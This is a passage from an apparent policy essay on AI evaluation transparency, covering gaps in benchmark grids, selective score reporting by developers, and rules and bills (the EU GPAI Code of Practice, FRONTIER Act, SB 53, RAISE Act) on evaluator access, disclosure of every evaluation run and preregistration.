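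Losing whole rows widens the bounds more. Wang could not test two of the 18 AI models planned for MIRROR, so the bounds on any average over all 18 would be at least 11 points apart on a 0–100 scale. Auditing AI models with public weights avoids this problem, because nobody can withdraw them.

Several rules and bills deal with refused access, though only for safety testing. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) commits signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable AI models on the market, but it doesn't restore access to retired models. A developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Publication matters because an audit whose bad results stay private has the same selection problem as the grid.

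The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would require the largest developers to give licensed verifiers access to the records and systems they need. Verifiers would have to describe any material limit on that access in their reports, so readers would at least learn about the non-response. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare a revised version of this bill with two newer ones, including the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They also report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent testing of the most capable AI models. According to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, the state House version lacks this requirement,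 and the two chambers have until January 5 to agree.

### A list of every evaluation run

Developers could make much of this guesswork unnecessary by disclosing which tests they ran. For each released AI model, a useful list would give:

- every benchmark the developer ran on it, with the settings and the number of runs
- every score, or the reason for not publishing one
- the items dropped from each test, and whether the developer chose them before seeing the results
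- how many other versions the developer scored before choosing this one for release

Even without the unpublished scores, the list would show which empty cells nobody ran and which a developer withheld. In the earlier table, an analyst who knows that at most 10% of the empty cells were withheld, and assumes that the rest match their predictions on average, can narrow the range from 76.7 points to 7.7. Knowing how many versions were tested would help the analyst correct for developers publishing the highest of several scores.

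"Every evaluation" needs a careful definition. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that developers run the same benchmarks many times to track training, compare designs and choose which version to release. A complete log would consist mostly of scores for versions that nobody outside the company will use, which is why the list above includes only their number.

A list of tests written after the results are in can also be selective. Registering the planned tests beforehand makes later omissions visible. Wang preregistered an experiment on the inner workings of AI models and then dropped it for lack of computing power, but kept the original numbering, so readers can see that Experiment 7 is missing. If a benchmark's owner grades all submissions on its own server, the owner's log is another way to check for omissions.

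### Current rules and proposals

The EU Code comes closest to requiring such a list. Before releasing an AI model, signatories must send the EU's AI Office "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", along with descriptions of how they ran and scored the tests. They must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to spot a grading fault that affects most answers, but too few to estimate accuracy well. For a model that is right half the time, the standard error is 22 percentage points. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 100 would reduce the standard error to 5 points.

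This wouldn't fill a public benchmark grid, because the reports go to a regulator and a score on an ordinary mathematics test may not count as relevant to systemic risk. The Code is also a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act, as its drafters explain in a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*.

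American state laws require less detail. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the transparency reports required by the two laws as identical. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the approach as letting companies design and disclose their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. Random audits would be a good way for those bodies to check the claims.

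The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would go further by requiring developers to publish each catastrophic-risk assessment they conduct under their own safety framework, along with its results, though it allows redactions. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that, like the FRONTIER Act, is not law, does cover ordinary benchmarks. It lists performance on "public or industry standard benchmarks" among its disclosures, but a developer could report how well a model performed without listing every run.

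Researchers have proposed stricter preregistration norms for their own field. *Reproducibility* (2025) observed that AI research venues did not require preregistration and argued that they should. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals and conferences at least require authors who didn't preregister to explain why, and that reviewers ask how many configurations were tried. For tests of whether an AI model can be made to cause harm, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that evaluators register their sampling strategy and decision criteria before the release decision. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological risk tests, gives full credit only to reports that state whether the developer registered in advance, publicly or with a credible third party, which results would change its conclusion.

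*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a preregistered audit of model rankings, shows how much record-keeping this can involve. It logged 147 amendments to its plan, kept every negative result, and halted and redid four defective runs. A developer that kept such a log for its benchmark tests would already have most of the list above.
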